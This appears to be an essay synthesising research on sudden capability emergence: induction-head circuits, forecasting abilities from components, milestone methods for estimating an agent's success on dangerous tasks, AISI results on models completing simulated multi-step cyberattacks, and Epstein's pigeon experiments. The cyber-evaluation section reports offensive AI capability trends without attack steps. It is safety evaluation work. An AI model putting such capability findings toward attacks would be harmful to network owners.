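Each number moves in the direction that lowers the loss, at a speed equal to the slope:

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

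While b is 0.01, a improves at about a hundredth of the speed it would have if b were 1.

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − u) = 2u(1 − u).

The ratio u/(1 − u) therefore grows as e^(2t). From a = b = 0.01, or u = 0.0001, the circuit takes 3.5 time units to reach 10 per cent of full strength and 2.2 more to reach 90 per cent. If a researcher supplies b at full strength, the equation for a becomes da/dt = 1 − a. Then a reaches 10 per cent in only 0.1 time units, but takes the same 2.2 to rise from there to 90 per cent.

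The table assumes that each factor still to be learned starts at 0.01 and that any others are already at full strength. When all three must be learned, the speed of each is proportional to the product of the other two, so each starts at a ten-thousandth of its full speed.

| Factors still to be learned | Time to reach 10% | Further time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
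| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |

The wait also becomes more sensitive to the starting values. Halving them adds 0.7 time units to the wait with two factors but doubles it with three.

### Supplying the parts one at a time

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for such factors inside a real network. Their task used images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Each sequence showed two characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the network had to give. Each sequence used newly picked labels from a list of five, so the network could not succeed by memorising which label belonged to which character. The network was a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no other processing layers.

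Accuracy levelled off at 50 per cent because the network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one was correct. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. The network also did well on characters and pairs of labels not seen in training.

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit's work into five computations: attending to the previous token, copying its content forward, reading the right information from each position, matching the query to a key, and copying the label to the output. To find out which of these interact, they used clamping, holding chosen internal activations at set values throughout training to see what the rest of the network learns. Copying the weights of a trained first layer would have been an unfair test because networks with different random starts store the same information in different internal directions. A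 second layer learned much faster when the first layer had been trained from the same random start.

For these runs, they kept only one head in the second layer, the one that had become strongest in normal training.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
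| The whole first-layer part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | First-layer part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| First-layer part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First-layer part and matching | Copying | Smooth decline, no plateau |

Singh and colleagues grouped the five computations into three interacting subcircuits: the first-layer part, matching and copying. Reading the right information belongs partly to matching and partly to copying. They chose three because, even with the first-layer part supplied, the plateau remained until the network also had either matching or copying. Researchers had usually explained the jump by the two heads, neither of which is useful without the other, and had thought of copying as the easy part. If that explanation were complete, supplying the first-layer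 part would have removed the plateau, because only one component would have been left to learn.

The test is less complete for the first-layer part, because no clamp left it as the only part to be learned. Clamping that part also kept apart two kinds of information that a normal network has to untangle, so some of the speed-up may have come because the task was easier. The results on the three subcircuits held for five random starts.

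Supplying an imperfect component had an intermediate effect. When the researchers clamped a second-layer head to attend only somewhat more to the right label than to the wrong one, the loss still declined without a plateau, but more slowly. As they reduced this difference in attention to zero, the plateau came back.

Which part delays the jump depends on the training data. Matching took longer to learn when the data had more characters, and copying took much longer when it had more labels, but neither change slowed the other part. Both changes delayed the jump, so a researcher could not have identified the part responsible from the overall curve alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could also delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

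In the full network, all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The strongest reached 98 per cent accuracy by itself, and the other seven together did equally well. The ability therefore requires every part of the circuit but not every head, because several heads can do the same job.

Each part also improves abruptly in normal training. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, corrected some of the parts by hand, and tested the rest. Copying seemed to appear abruptly, although it had improved smoothly when they trained it alone. The equations predict this, since a and b both change slowly at first and then speed up together. The explanation that an ability appears suddenly once its gradually learned components are complete therefore needs amending. Each component would improve gradually if the others were in place, but in normal training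 its progress depends on theirs.

### What improves during the plateau

In the equations, both factors start equal and nothing else in the network matters. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) found a more definite order in a similar task with eight labelled items in each sequence and 32 possible labels. The network had two layers with one attention head each, followed by a classifier that used their output to choose a label.

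Reddy tracked four quantities during training. In a slow first phase, the last position attended more to labels in general, and the network increasingly chose a label from the sequence, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The other two, attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label, stayed flat during this phase and then rose together when accuracy jumped. All six runs produced very similar curves for each quantity.

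These measurements could not show whether the slow phase was necessary, so Reddy removed parts of it. In a simplified model, blocking the growth of attention to labels in general did not affect the jump. Reddy then used sequences that contained every possible label exactly once, so that choosing a label from the sequence no longer helped. Only two of six runs learned the task, and the others settled slowly on a poor solution. This is probably because choosing labels from the sequence trains the classifier to recognise them, and without a working classifier the attention heads receive almost no useful training signal. This result is closer to the plain form of completion, since one component improves gradually and the others follow quickly once it is good enough.

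Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found the same order in a mathematical analysis, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They simplified a two-layer transformer until 19 numbers described everything it could learn, and found that only three grew large. These three control attention to the previous token, matching, and output of the retrieved label. When only these three could change, the network learned slightly faster than when all 19 could.

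Muşat and colleagues proved that the output component is learned first, then matching, then attention to the previous token. An untrained attention head averages over everything in the sequence. With N labelled items, the correct label's share of that average is proportional to 1/N, and this weak signal is enough to train the output. Matching depends on two such averages, one in each layer, so its signal is even weaker, proportional to 1/N². Once output and matching work, the signal for attending to the previous token is strong, so this last component can appear abruptly.

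Doubling the number of items should therefore roughly double the wait for output and quadruple the wait for the whole circuit. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the items and labels do not resemble one another, and that the correct label is always the last. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports measurements on a related recall task that come close to the prediction. The length of the plateau grew as the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs made it 4.8 times as long. Doubling the vocabulary made it 1.7 times as long, which fits Singh's finding about labels.

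*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* presents evidence that an intermediate strategy may delay the final one. It describes transformers that learned to predict random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They first guessed evenly, then predicted from how often each symbol had occurred, and finally switched rapidly to counting pairs. Reddy's simple strategy may have helped because it taught the network to output labels, which the induction circuit also needs. A strategy that shares fewer components with the final solution could lower the loss without preparing the network for that solution.

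The plateau does not seem to end because the right training text happens to turn up. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole of training, even though the induction score jumped. When the researchers placed influential samples in the period when the heads emerge, the samples helped more than random ones, whether they came from before, during or after the jump. The heads went on developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that period.

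### Moving the circuit into a new language model

Experiments on toy tasks don't show whether the same parts hold each other back when a model learns from ordinary text. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Reset*, using language models with 127 million parameters. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, copied chosen parts into a new model whose other weights were random, and then trained the new model on 30 million words of different English text. Unlike a clamped part, a copied part can still change during training.

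The researchers replaced everything in the trained model that was tied to particular tokens, so its vocabulary did not carry over. Starting from all its other layers still lowered perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among) from 88.4 to 70.9. The table shows how much of this reduction each set of parts achieved.

| Parts copied | Share of the full gain |
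|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads | 31% |
| Four induction heads | 19% |
| All six heads | 15% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |

Together, the first layer and the six heads achieved 79 per cent of the gain, compared with the 29 per cent (14 + 15) expected if their effects simply added. Restoring random weights in these parts of the trained model left only 6 per cent of the gain.

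The first layer contains a component that the two-head description leaves out. A previous-token head has to choose a position by its place in the text, regardless of which token is there, so it needs a signal that is the same at every position. The first layer adds this signal. Both kinds of head stopped working when Fittschen and colleagues switched off the part of the layer that produces it, but kept working when they replaced that part's output with its average.

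The table also suggests that previous-token heads were in short supply. With the first layer in place, adding them made a large difference, while adding the induction heads was hardly better than adding random heads. This agrees with the order Muşat and colleagues derived, in which attention to the previous token comes last.

Copied weights might have carried some knowledge of English along with the circuit. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialized model, guided by a few measurements of how the trained heads behaved on random tokens. That model reached a perplexity of 70.5, as good as starting from the whole trained model. Most of the benefit disappeared once models that started from entirely random weights had formed their own induction circuits, between about 15 and 30 million words into training.

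### When the circuit forms in larger models

A simple formula predicts when induction heads begin to form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared language models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If B is the number of texts in each training step and C the length of each text in tokens, the heads begin to form after about

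574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference. Baherwani and colleagues did see earlier jumps in larger models, but their comparison went down to 14 million parameters. The amount of repetition in the text affected the heads in another way. When fewer passages contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, the heads became weaker but started to form at about the same point. When only 30 per cent of passages did, no induction heads formed.

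Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured when the circuit formed in three public models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if it gave the right token at least 50 times as much attention as other positions, and dated the circuit to the first checkpoint with three such heads. This checkpoint came at about 6 billion training tokens for Pythia, 23 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE. Training data may explain the difference, since OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same collection of web text and Pythia on a different one, but the models also differ in design.

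These dates are the latest at which the circuits could have matured, because Xu's checkpoints are far apart. The main comparison has no Pythia checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check, Xu found a head that already gave the right token 125 times the baseline attention at about 2.1 billion tokens. Aoyama's formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens for the start of the process in Pythia. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its circuit may have formed much earlier. To see the heads form in detail, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) had to retrain a small Pythia model and save it every 100 steps.

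These gaps matter less for Xu's comparison of induction circuits with attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. Many heads in trained language models become sinks. Half of OLMo's heads had done so by 264 billion tokens of training and half of OLMoE's by 419 billion, in each case more than ten times as many tokens as the model's induction circuits took to form. In OLMo, the share of such heads jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in OLMoE it rose gradually. Sudden changes in attention can therefore happen at quite different points in training, and knowing when one happened does little to predict when another will.

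The ability to continue a pattern also outlasted the heads that first provided it. Of all the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times. Xu had only one training run of each model, so which heads were involved may be due to chance. In Pythia, the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, and removing them from the finished model no longer harmed its performance on repeated patterns. In OLMoE, two of the strongest early heads changed roles within the circuit. They began attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is a step towards finding what followed it. One of them had lost its induction pattern completely, yet removing it still lowered the finished model's score by 3.1 percentage points on a test where the model scored only 4 to 5 per cent.

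## Forecasting a sudden ability from its components

Xu dated attention circuits by looking back over finished training runs. A forecast has to be made while the learner still fails at the whole task. If the task requires all of a set of components, and a researcher can measure each one and extrapolate its curve, multiplying the extrapolated curves predicts when the ability will appear.

This works only with the right list of components, the right rule for combining them, and measurements taken in the conditions where the components will be used. A single omission can spoil the date. Suppose a task seems to need four components, each of which works on 60 per cent of attempts today and gains 10 percentage points a year. A fifth, which nobody has measured, starts at zero and gains 10 points a year too. After three years:

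Forecast from four components: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66
Actual success with the fifth: 0.9⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.20

The task reaches 66 per cent only when the fifth component does, 3.6 years later than forecast. The list could also omit the link between the four components, which would make the forecast too early even if all four tests were perfect. If the list instead includes a component that the learner doesn't need, the ability appears earlier than forecast.

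### A warning sign inside small networks

Forecasting is easiest when researchers already know the mechanism. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast when an ability would appear in each training run of small models, using precursors, which are internal changes that normally come before the ability. Separate forecasts matter because Baherwani and colleagues found that onset times varied widely between seeds, so an average for models of a given size is a poor predictor for any one run.

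A precursor alone was unreliable, because a component that is useful by itself will develop whether or not the rest of the mechanism follows. In one artificial language, information about the previous token was useful for the task by itself. Howe blocked the full ability in ten runs, and the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten. A rule that required signs based on the mechanism to appear together gave no false alarms, and its timing correlated perfectly with that of the ability.

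In three families of public language models, the precursor also came before the ability. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, at a billion training tokens, had the precursor but not the ability. The Pythia models Howe examined all gained the ability at the same token count, so we can't use them to test whether the method distinguishes runs that gain it early from runs that gain it late.

When the mechanism is unknown, other tasks may help forecast an ability. Liu and colleagues predicted the curves of composite tasks they had left out, with R² between 0.68 and 0.84. But they predicted each task from others over the same stretch of training, which is easier than predicting performance later in training from earlier performance.

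### Bringing the onset forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict sudden abilities using fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, rather than a list of components. A fine-tuned model rises above chance earlier in its general training than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning examples make this happen earlier still. Snell and colleagues measured how far that point moved and extrapolated back to a model with no fine-tuning.

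They described accuracy with a line that is flat and then rises:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the model's loss on general text, B is the accuracy floor, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise above the floor. E is modeled as k · (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and all the constants are fitted together. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the forecast.

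The fits used 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA checkpoints, which scored near chance without fine-tuning. The true onset came from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tests covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammatical judgement. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats (the usual unit of loss) of the true onset.

Snell and colleagues then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early they could forecast successfully. For exam questions, the first model to rise above chance had taken 4.3 times as much computation as the best model used in the forecast. The factor was 3.9 for mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. By comparison, OpenAI has forecast performance across a thousandfold increase in computation, but for abilities that its smaller models already had to some degree.

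Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model (70 billion parameters) solved 0.16 per cent. They predicted that models trained the same way would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. That is 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, so at this scale an error of 0.1 nats, which they counted as a success, would mean a more than twofold difference in model size.

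The method forecasts when accuracy starts to rise, which can be long before the model succeeds reliably. Snell and colleagues don't know whether it works because fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way or because it brings out an ability the model already has. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use components it already has, it resembles the practice on pairs that helped Yuan's model. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many different skills.

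### Estimating an agent's success from milestones

An agent is a language model that software prompts repeatedly so that it can use tools and act on the results. Developers want to know how often an agent can complete a dangerous task, even if it almost never succeeds. If the success rate is one in a thousand, they need a thousand attempts on average to see one success. If the task has three stages that each succeed one time in ten, they can estimate each stage's success rate from far fewer attempts.

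Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed two methods for making such forecasts in 2024, and Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method divides a task into ordered stages and starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the success rates for the stages. Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people as the starting points, while Højmark and colleagues used the agent's own successful work.

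Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each stage depended on the previous result. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o. When success required the right answer at every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5 per cent confidence interval on just one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

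The product rule worked when the grading enforced it, but it underestimated the agents' success when they could reach the answer in other ways. It also underestimated success in Wan's test of long software jobs, where models finished far more jobs than the product predicted. Højmark and colleagues expect this error to grow with task complexity, because a large task usually has more possible routes.

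The other method was even less accurate. An expert goes through several possible next actions, from most to least probable, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the expert always picks the first action, each step halves the estimate, so an agent that never needs help on a ten-step task gets an estimated success rate of about one in a thousand. The estimates were too low on every task and correlated only weakly with the true rates.

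The right combination rule also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that have to start again after each failure with agents that keep the milestones they have passed. With four milestones, 100 attempts in total and a 5 per cent chance of passing a milestone at each attempt, an agent that always returns to the start has at most a 0.06 per cent chance of completing the task. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in the 100 attempts, which gives it a 74 per cent chance.

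Repeated failure in milestone tests is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can conclude with 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 per cent. This limit holds for up to 169 attempts if the agent always starts again, or 185 with a computer-assisted bound, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress.

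Even these limits assume that the agent does no better at a milestone in real use than in the test. It may do worse. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, and a prepared starting point contains no earlier mistakes. Milestone estimates can therefore be too high as well as too low, though in Højmark's experiments the alternative routes mattered more.

### Steps and complete runs on simulated networks

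The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks on simulated computer networks without human help. One network, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average number of steps completed reflects partial progress, but a run counts as complete only if the model finishes all 32.

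The table combines results from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The budget is the number of tokens a model may use in one run. Each row is a different model, except that Claude Opus 4.6 appears at two budgets and Claude Mythos Preview in two versions.

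| Model | Budget | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

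From Opus 4.6 to the first version of Mythos Preview, average progress rose from 50 to 69 per cent of the chain, while complete runs went from none to three in ten. Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview is the closest these results come to tracking one learner over time, but with ten runs each, the difference between three and six complete runs could easily be chance.

The rise in step counts was a warning, as it lasted a year and a half while no model completed a run, but it was much less useful for predicting the date. At the 10-million-token budget, the average grew by about 8 steps in 18 months. At that pace, it would have taken another four years to reach 32. The first complete runs came about two months after those 18 months, from a stronger model with ten times the budget.

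A simple chain model shows that the average number of steps completed only loosely predicts how often runs finish. If every step succeeds with probability p and a 32-step run ends at its first failure, the average number of steps completed is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). An average of 16 implies p ≈ 0.953 and a completion rate of 22 per cent, and an average of 22 implies p ≈ 0.976 and a rate of 46 per cent. The observed rates were 0 and 30 per cent. Ten runs are too few to rule out the model, but a few hard steps late in the chain would produce the same shortfall.

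AISI also tests narrower skills on separate tasks. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. They also succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so these tests can no longer measure much further improvement. In this case, even progress in the component skills was hard to extrapolate.

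A failed run can also be misleading about which component is missing. Mythos Preview at first failed on Cooling Tower, a network built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a similar case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing a state from earlier in a task, but usually it had never reached that state.

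The most recent results show how quickly models can go from never completing a chain to completing it reliably. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 successes, and says AISI's head had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". These are again separate models, so the jump doesn't show how abruptly either newer model learned.

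### Early warning without a date

A model that has all the components of an ability is more likely to gain it suddenly than one that lacks several. But once the components are in place, their learning curves are little help in predicting when the model will learn to combine them. Yuan's model, for example, was good at single functions but failed on most pairs until it had practised pairs. A forecast based on the single functions would have been wrong before that practice, and their curves could not have been used to predict when the practice would happen.

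A missing component is firmer evidence, because a task that needs the component can't be done without it. But Højmark's results show how hard it is to be sure that a task can't be done another way. Wrongly ruling out a dangerous ability is also the more serious error for someone who has to prepare for it, because the ability then appears without warning.

Tests of narrow skills and tests of long tasks are more informative together. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, getting only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI notes that step counts can't show whether such a model lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long chain of steps. Starting the model where it stalled,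 with the earlier steps already completed, would help distinguish these explanations. If it still failed, it would probably be missing a component skill, whereas success would make difficulty sustaining the whole chain the likelier explanation.

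## Pigeons that combined separately trained behaviours

Nobody could list everything Sultan had learned before he first encountered the box. The psychologist Robert Epstein, then at Harvard, avoided this problem by using pigeons, which start with almost none of the component skills. A pigeon doesn't normally push objects towards targets or climb on one thing to reach another, so what it does with a box and a banana depends heavily on its training. Epstein and colleagues taught eleven pigeons different parts of the solution to Köhler's problem and then tested them.

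### Eleven birds and a toy banana

The full training had three parts. First, a bird learned to push a cardboard box, 8 centimetres high, towards a green spot at the base of the chamber wall. The trainers began by rewarding any push with grain, and then rewarded pecks at the spot. Next they mounted the box on a thin wire, so that it slid only in a straight line, and rewarded the bird for looking at the spot and pushing the box towards it. They then removed the wire and gradually increased the distance. They also left the bird with the box but no spot, and withheld grain until the pushing faded, a procedure psychologists call extinction. The three birds that later solved the problem fastest took one, four and eight weeks to become proficient at pushing.

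In the second part, the trainers fixed the box to the floor under a toy banana, and the bird learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana for grain. In the third, they left the bird alone with the banana hanging out of reach until the bird stopped jumping or flying at it.

For the test, the researchers hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor near the edge of the chamber, put the box elsewhere, and omitted the green spot. No bird had earned grain by pushing the box towards the banana. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (Epstein, 1985) reports the times for the three fastest birds.

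| What the birds had learned | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 3 | Solved in 49, 67 and 101 seconds |
| All three parts, with bright film lights during the test | 1 | Solved after 24 minutes |
| Pushing to the spot, climbing and pecking, but no extinction of jumping | 1 | Solved after about 7 minutes |
| Climbing, pecking and aimless pushing | 2 | One solved after more than 14 minutes, one failed |
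| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Pecking, but no climbing | 2 | Both failed, although the box stood under the banana |

The three fast birds all stretched and turned beneath the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each began to push the box towards the banana, looking up and correcting its course. It stopped in the right place, climbed the box and pecked the banana. The bird under the lights solved the problem just under four minutes after the researchers dimmed them. The bird that had kept its habit of jumping spent several minutes leaping at the banana, as Köhler's chimpanzees had done, before it pushed the box.

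All five birds that had learned both to push towards the spot and to climb and peck found the solution, compared with one of the six that lacked part of this training. If the training had made no difference, the chance that all five would be among the six successful birds would be one in 77. The birds that failed also did so in ways that fit what they had not learned. The aimless pushers moved the box over much of the floor and rarely looked up. A bird that does this for long enough will eventually push the box under the banana.

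The researchers had trained both components in these birds before the first success, unlike in Sultan, and only the combination was missing. The pigeons are therefore a good example of a late connection. However, a single solution by each bird shows an abrupt first success but doesn't establish that the bird could repeat it reliably.

Epstein's (1984) letter to *Nature*, *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving*, contrasted the pigeons with a canary that needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into place. By then the canary had learned the whole sequence through reward, so its success, unlike success on a first attempt, could not show that separate behaviours had combined without further training.

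### From confusion to the first peck

Epstein calls a trained behaviour, together with the stimuli that evoke it, a repertoire. He uses "interconnection" to mean the joining of separately trained repertoires into a sequence that nobody trained. He explains the bird's behaviour moment by moment, most fully in *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It* (1985).

In Epstein's account, the bird looks confused at the start of the test because the scene resembles both training situations. The box prompts pushing, while the box and banana together prompt climbing and pecking. These two repertoires compete, so the bird turns from one object to the other. Epstein compares it to a driver who sees red and green lights at once and alternates between the brake and the accelerator.

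Neither behaviour brings grain, so the competition between them is unstable. Reaching for the banana fades sooner because the bird has already learned that reaching is useless when the banana hangs too high. The bird therefore faces the box more and more directly and begins to push it.

Each push towards the banana also makes the scene look more like the one in which the bird learned to climb and peck. Epstein calls this automatic chaining, in which one behaviour changes the surroundings, or the animal's view of them, in a way that makes another more likely. The bird can stop in the right place without a plan, because the tendency to climb becomes stronger there than the tendency to push. Two of the three fast birds climbed and stretched before the box had reached the banana, as one would expect if the tendency to climb grew gradually during the approach.

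The pigeons combined their behaviours without practising the combination, whereas the language model that Yuan and colleagues trained on string functions needed practice on pairs of them. One reason may be that the pigeon's first behaviour leaves a physical result, a box under a banana, and the second behaviour starts from there. The pigeons' training therefore covered the intermediate state, which He and colleagues suspected was often missing when language models practise skills separately.

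### Why the birds pushed towards the banana

The birds had learned to push the box towards a green spot, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know why the birds now pushed it towards a banana.

The gap includes why the birds pushed the box at all, as well as the direction they pushed it. The trainers had extinguished pushing in the absence of the spot, so a bird should hardly have pushed a box with no spot in sight. Something about the banana must have served as the cue in place of the spot.

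The pigeons are unlikely to have pushed the box towards the banana because it resembled the green spot, since the two don't look alike. Epstein describes a small pilot study in which two birds that had learned to push towards the spot, but had never pecked the banana, did not push the box towards the banana. After the trainers had rewarded them for pecking it, both birds looked at the banana and pushed the box towards it. Epstein calls this functional generalization, meaning that the banana takes over the spot's role because both have a history of reward. The term describes the result more than it explains how this happens. Epstein and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, suggested by N. E. Miller, that a tendency to peck towards the banana combines with the tendency to push and so directs the pushes.

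In Luciano's *Problem Solving Behavior* (1991), two pigeons learned to push the box towards the spot and two learned to push it away from the spot. All four learned to peck the banana for food. In the test, one of the birds trained to push the box away did the same with the banana, pushing the box away from it five times in one trial and twice in the next. The simpler possibility, a tendency to approach the banana, can't explain this. The bird seems to have treated the banana as it had treated the spot.

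The other bird trained to push away never pushed the box towards or away from the banana, although it had the same two kinds of experience. Epstein's two conditions may be necessary, but they are not sufficient. Luciano noticed that during training this bird had usually faced the spot without pecking it. It pecked the spot in 28 per cent of its rewarded pushing sequences, compared with 48 to 83 per cent for the other four birds. The banana may take over the spot's role more easily if the bird has pecked both, but this is only a hypothesis because the study had just five birds.

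### Three and four repertoires

The birds in the first study had learned climbing and pecking as one repertoire, so they had often seen the box under the banana. Epstein next taught a single bird to push, climb and peck in three separate kinds of session, in which the box and the banana never appeared together. After 39 sessions over 11 weeks, the bird solved the problem in 59.5 seconds, faster than two of the three earlier birds that had solved it quickly.

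Its performance was much less smooth, though. The box reached the banana after about 34 seconds, and the bird pecked the box weakly back and forth for nearly 18 seconds more. Then it climbed up facing the wrong way, made a preening movement, stumbled, turned, and pecked the banana almost ten seconds after starting to climb. Epstein judged the performance not especially insightful, because it lacked the continuity that Köhler required.

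Automatic chaining explains some of the difference. This bird had never seen the box under the banana, so it hadn't learned to treat that arrangement as a cue to stop pushing. It pushed the box a little too far and then back again, because the banana was still the target. Epstein uses another process, resurgence, to explain why it eventually climbed. When a behaviour that worked recently stops working, an animal tends to return to others that worked in similar conditions in the past, much as a person whose doorknob won't turn may pull harder, kick the door or shout. The bird's pushing faded because it went unrewarded, and climbing returned. When the bird turned round on the box, it saw the banana and pecked it.

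The account fits the start of the test less well. It predicts some climbing then, because the box by itself had been the signal for climbing in training, but there was none. Epstein expected other birds to show this early climbing.

The final sequence was the same as in the first study, but only birds that had learned its last two acts together performed it smoothly. With one bird the comparison is weak, but it suggests that smoothness may depend on how the trainers divided the task.

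Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, then made the problem harder by putting the box behind a transparent door. One bird learned four behaviours separately: opening the door, pushing the box towards the spot, climbing, and pecking the banana. In the test, it began to peck the door open after about 10 seconds and kept pecking long after the door was open. At 107 seconds it started to push the box out. Halfway across the chamber it stopped, climbed up and stretched towards the banana, which was still out of reach. It got down, pecked the door again, tried climbing again, and only then pushed the box the rest of the way. It reached the banana after 237 seconds.

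Epstein described the test as "my first and only attempt" with four repertoires, so he was not picking out a success from a series of failures. But a single success can't show how often four repertoires would combine. Epstein pointed out that they might not. The bird could easily have trapped the box behind the open door, for instance, or tried a necessary behaviour so early that it had faded by the time it was needed.

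### Generativity theory

Epstein turned these ideas into a set of equations, which he calls generativity theory. Every possible behaviour has a probability, and all the probabilities change together in small steps. If y is the probability of one behaviour at step n and y′ that of another, the four rules are:

Extinction: y(n+1) = y(n) − ε · y(n)

Reinforcement: y(n+1) = y(n) + α · (1 − y(n))

Resurgence: y(n+1) = y(n) − λ · (1 − y(n)) · y′(n), if λ is negative and y′ is falling

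Automatic chaining: y(n+1) = y(n) + λ · (1 − y(n)) · y′(n), if λ is positive and y′ is rising

The constant ε sets how quickly an unrewarded behaviour fades, α sets how quickly reward strengthens it, and λ measures how one behaviour affects another. Suppose the probability of pushing has just risen to 0.6, the probability of climbing is 0.1, and λ is 0.2. Chaining then raises the probability of climbing to about 0.21 in one step (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6).

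Under the theory, gradual changes can also look sudden because behaviours compete. An observer sees only what the bird does, which is usually its most probable behaviour at that moment. If the tendency to reach for the banana slowly falls while the tendency to push slowly rises, the bird appears to switch abruptly when pushing becomes more likely than reaching, even if both tendencies change at a steady pace. This competition distinguishes the switch from a late success under the conjunctive rule.

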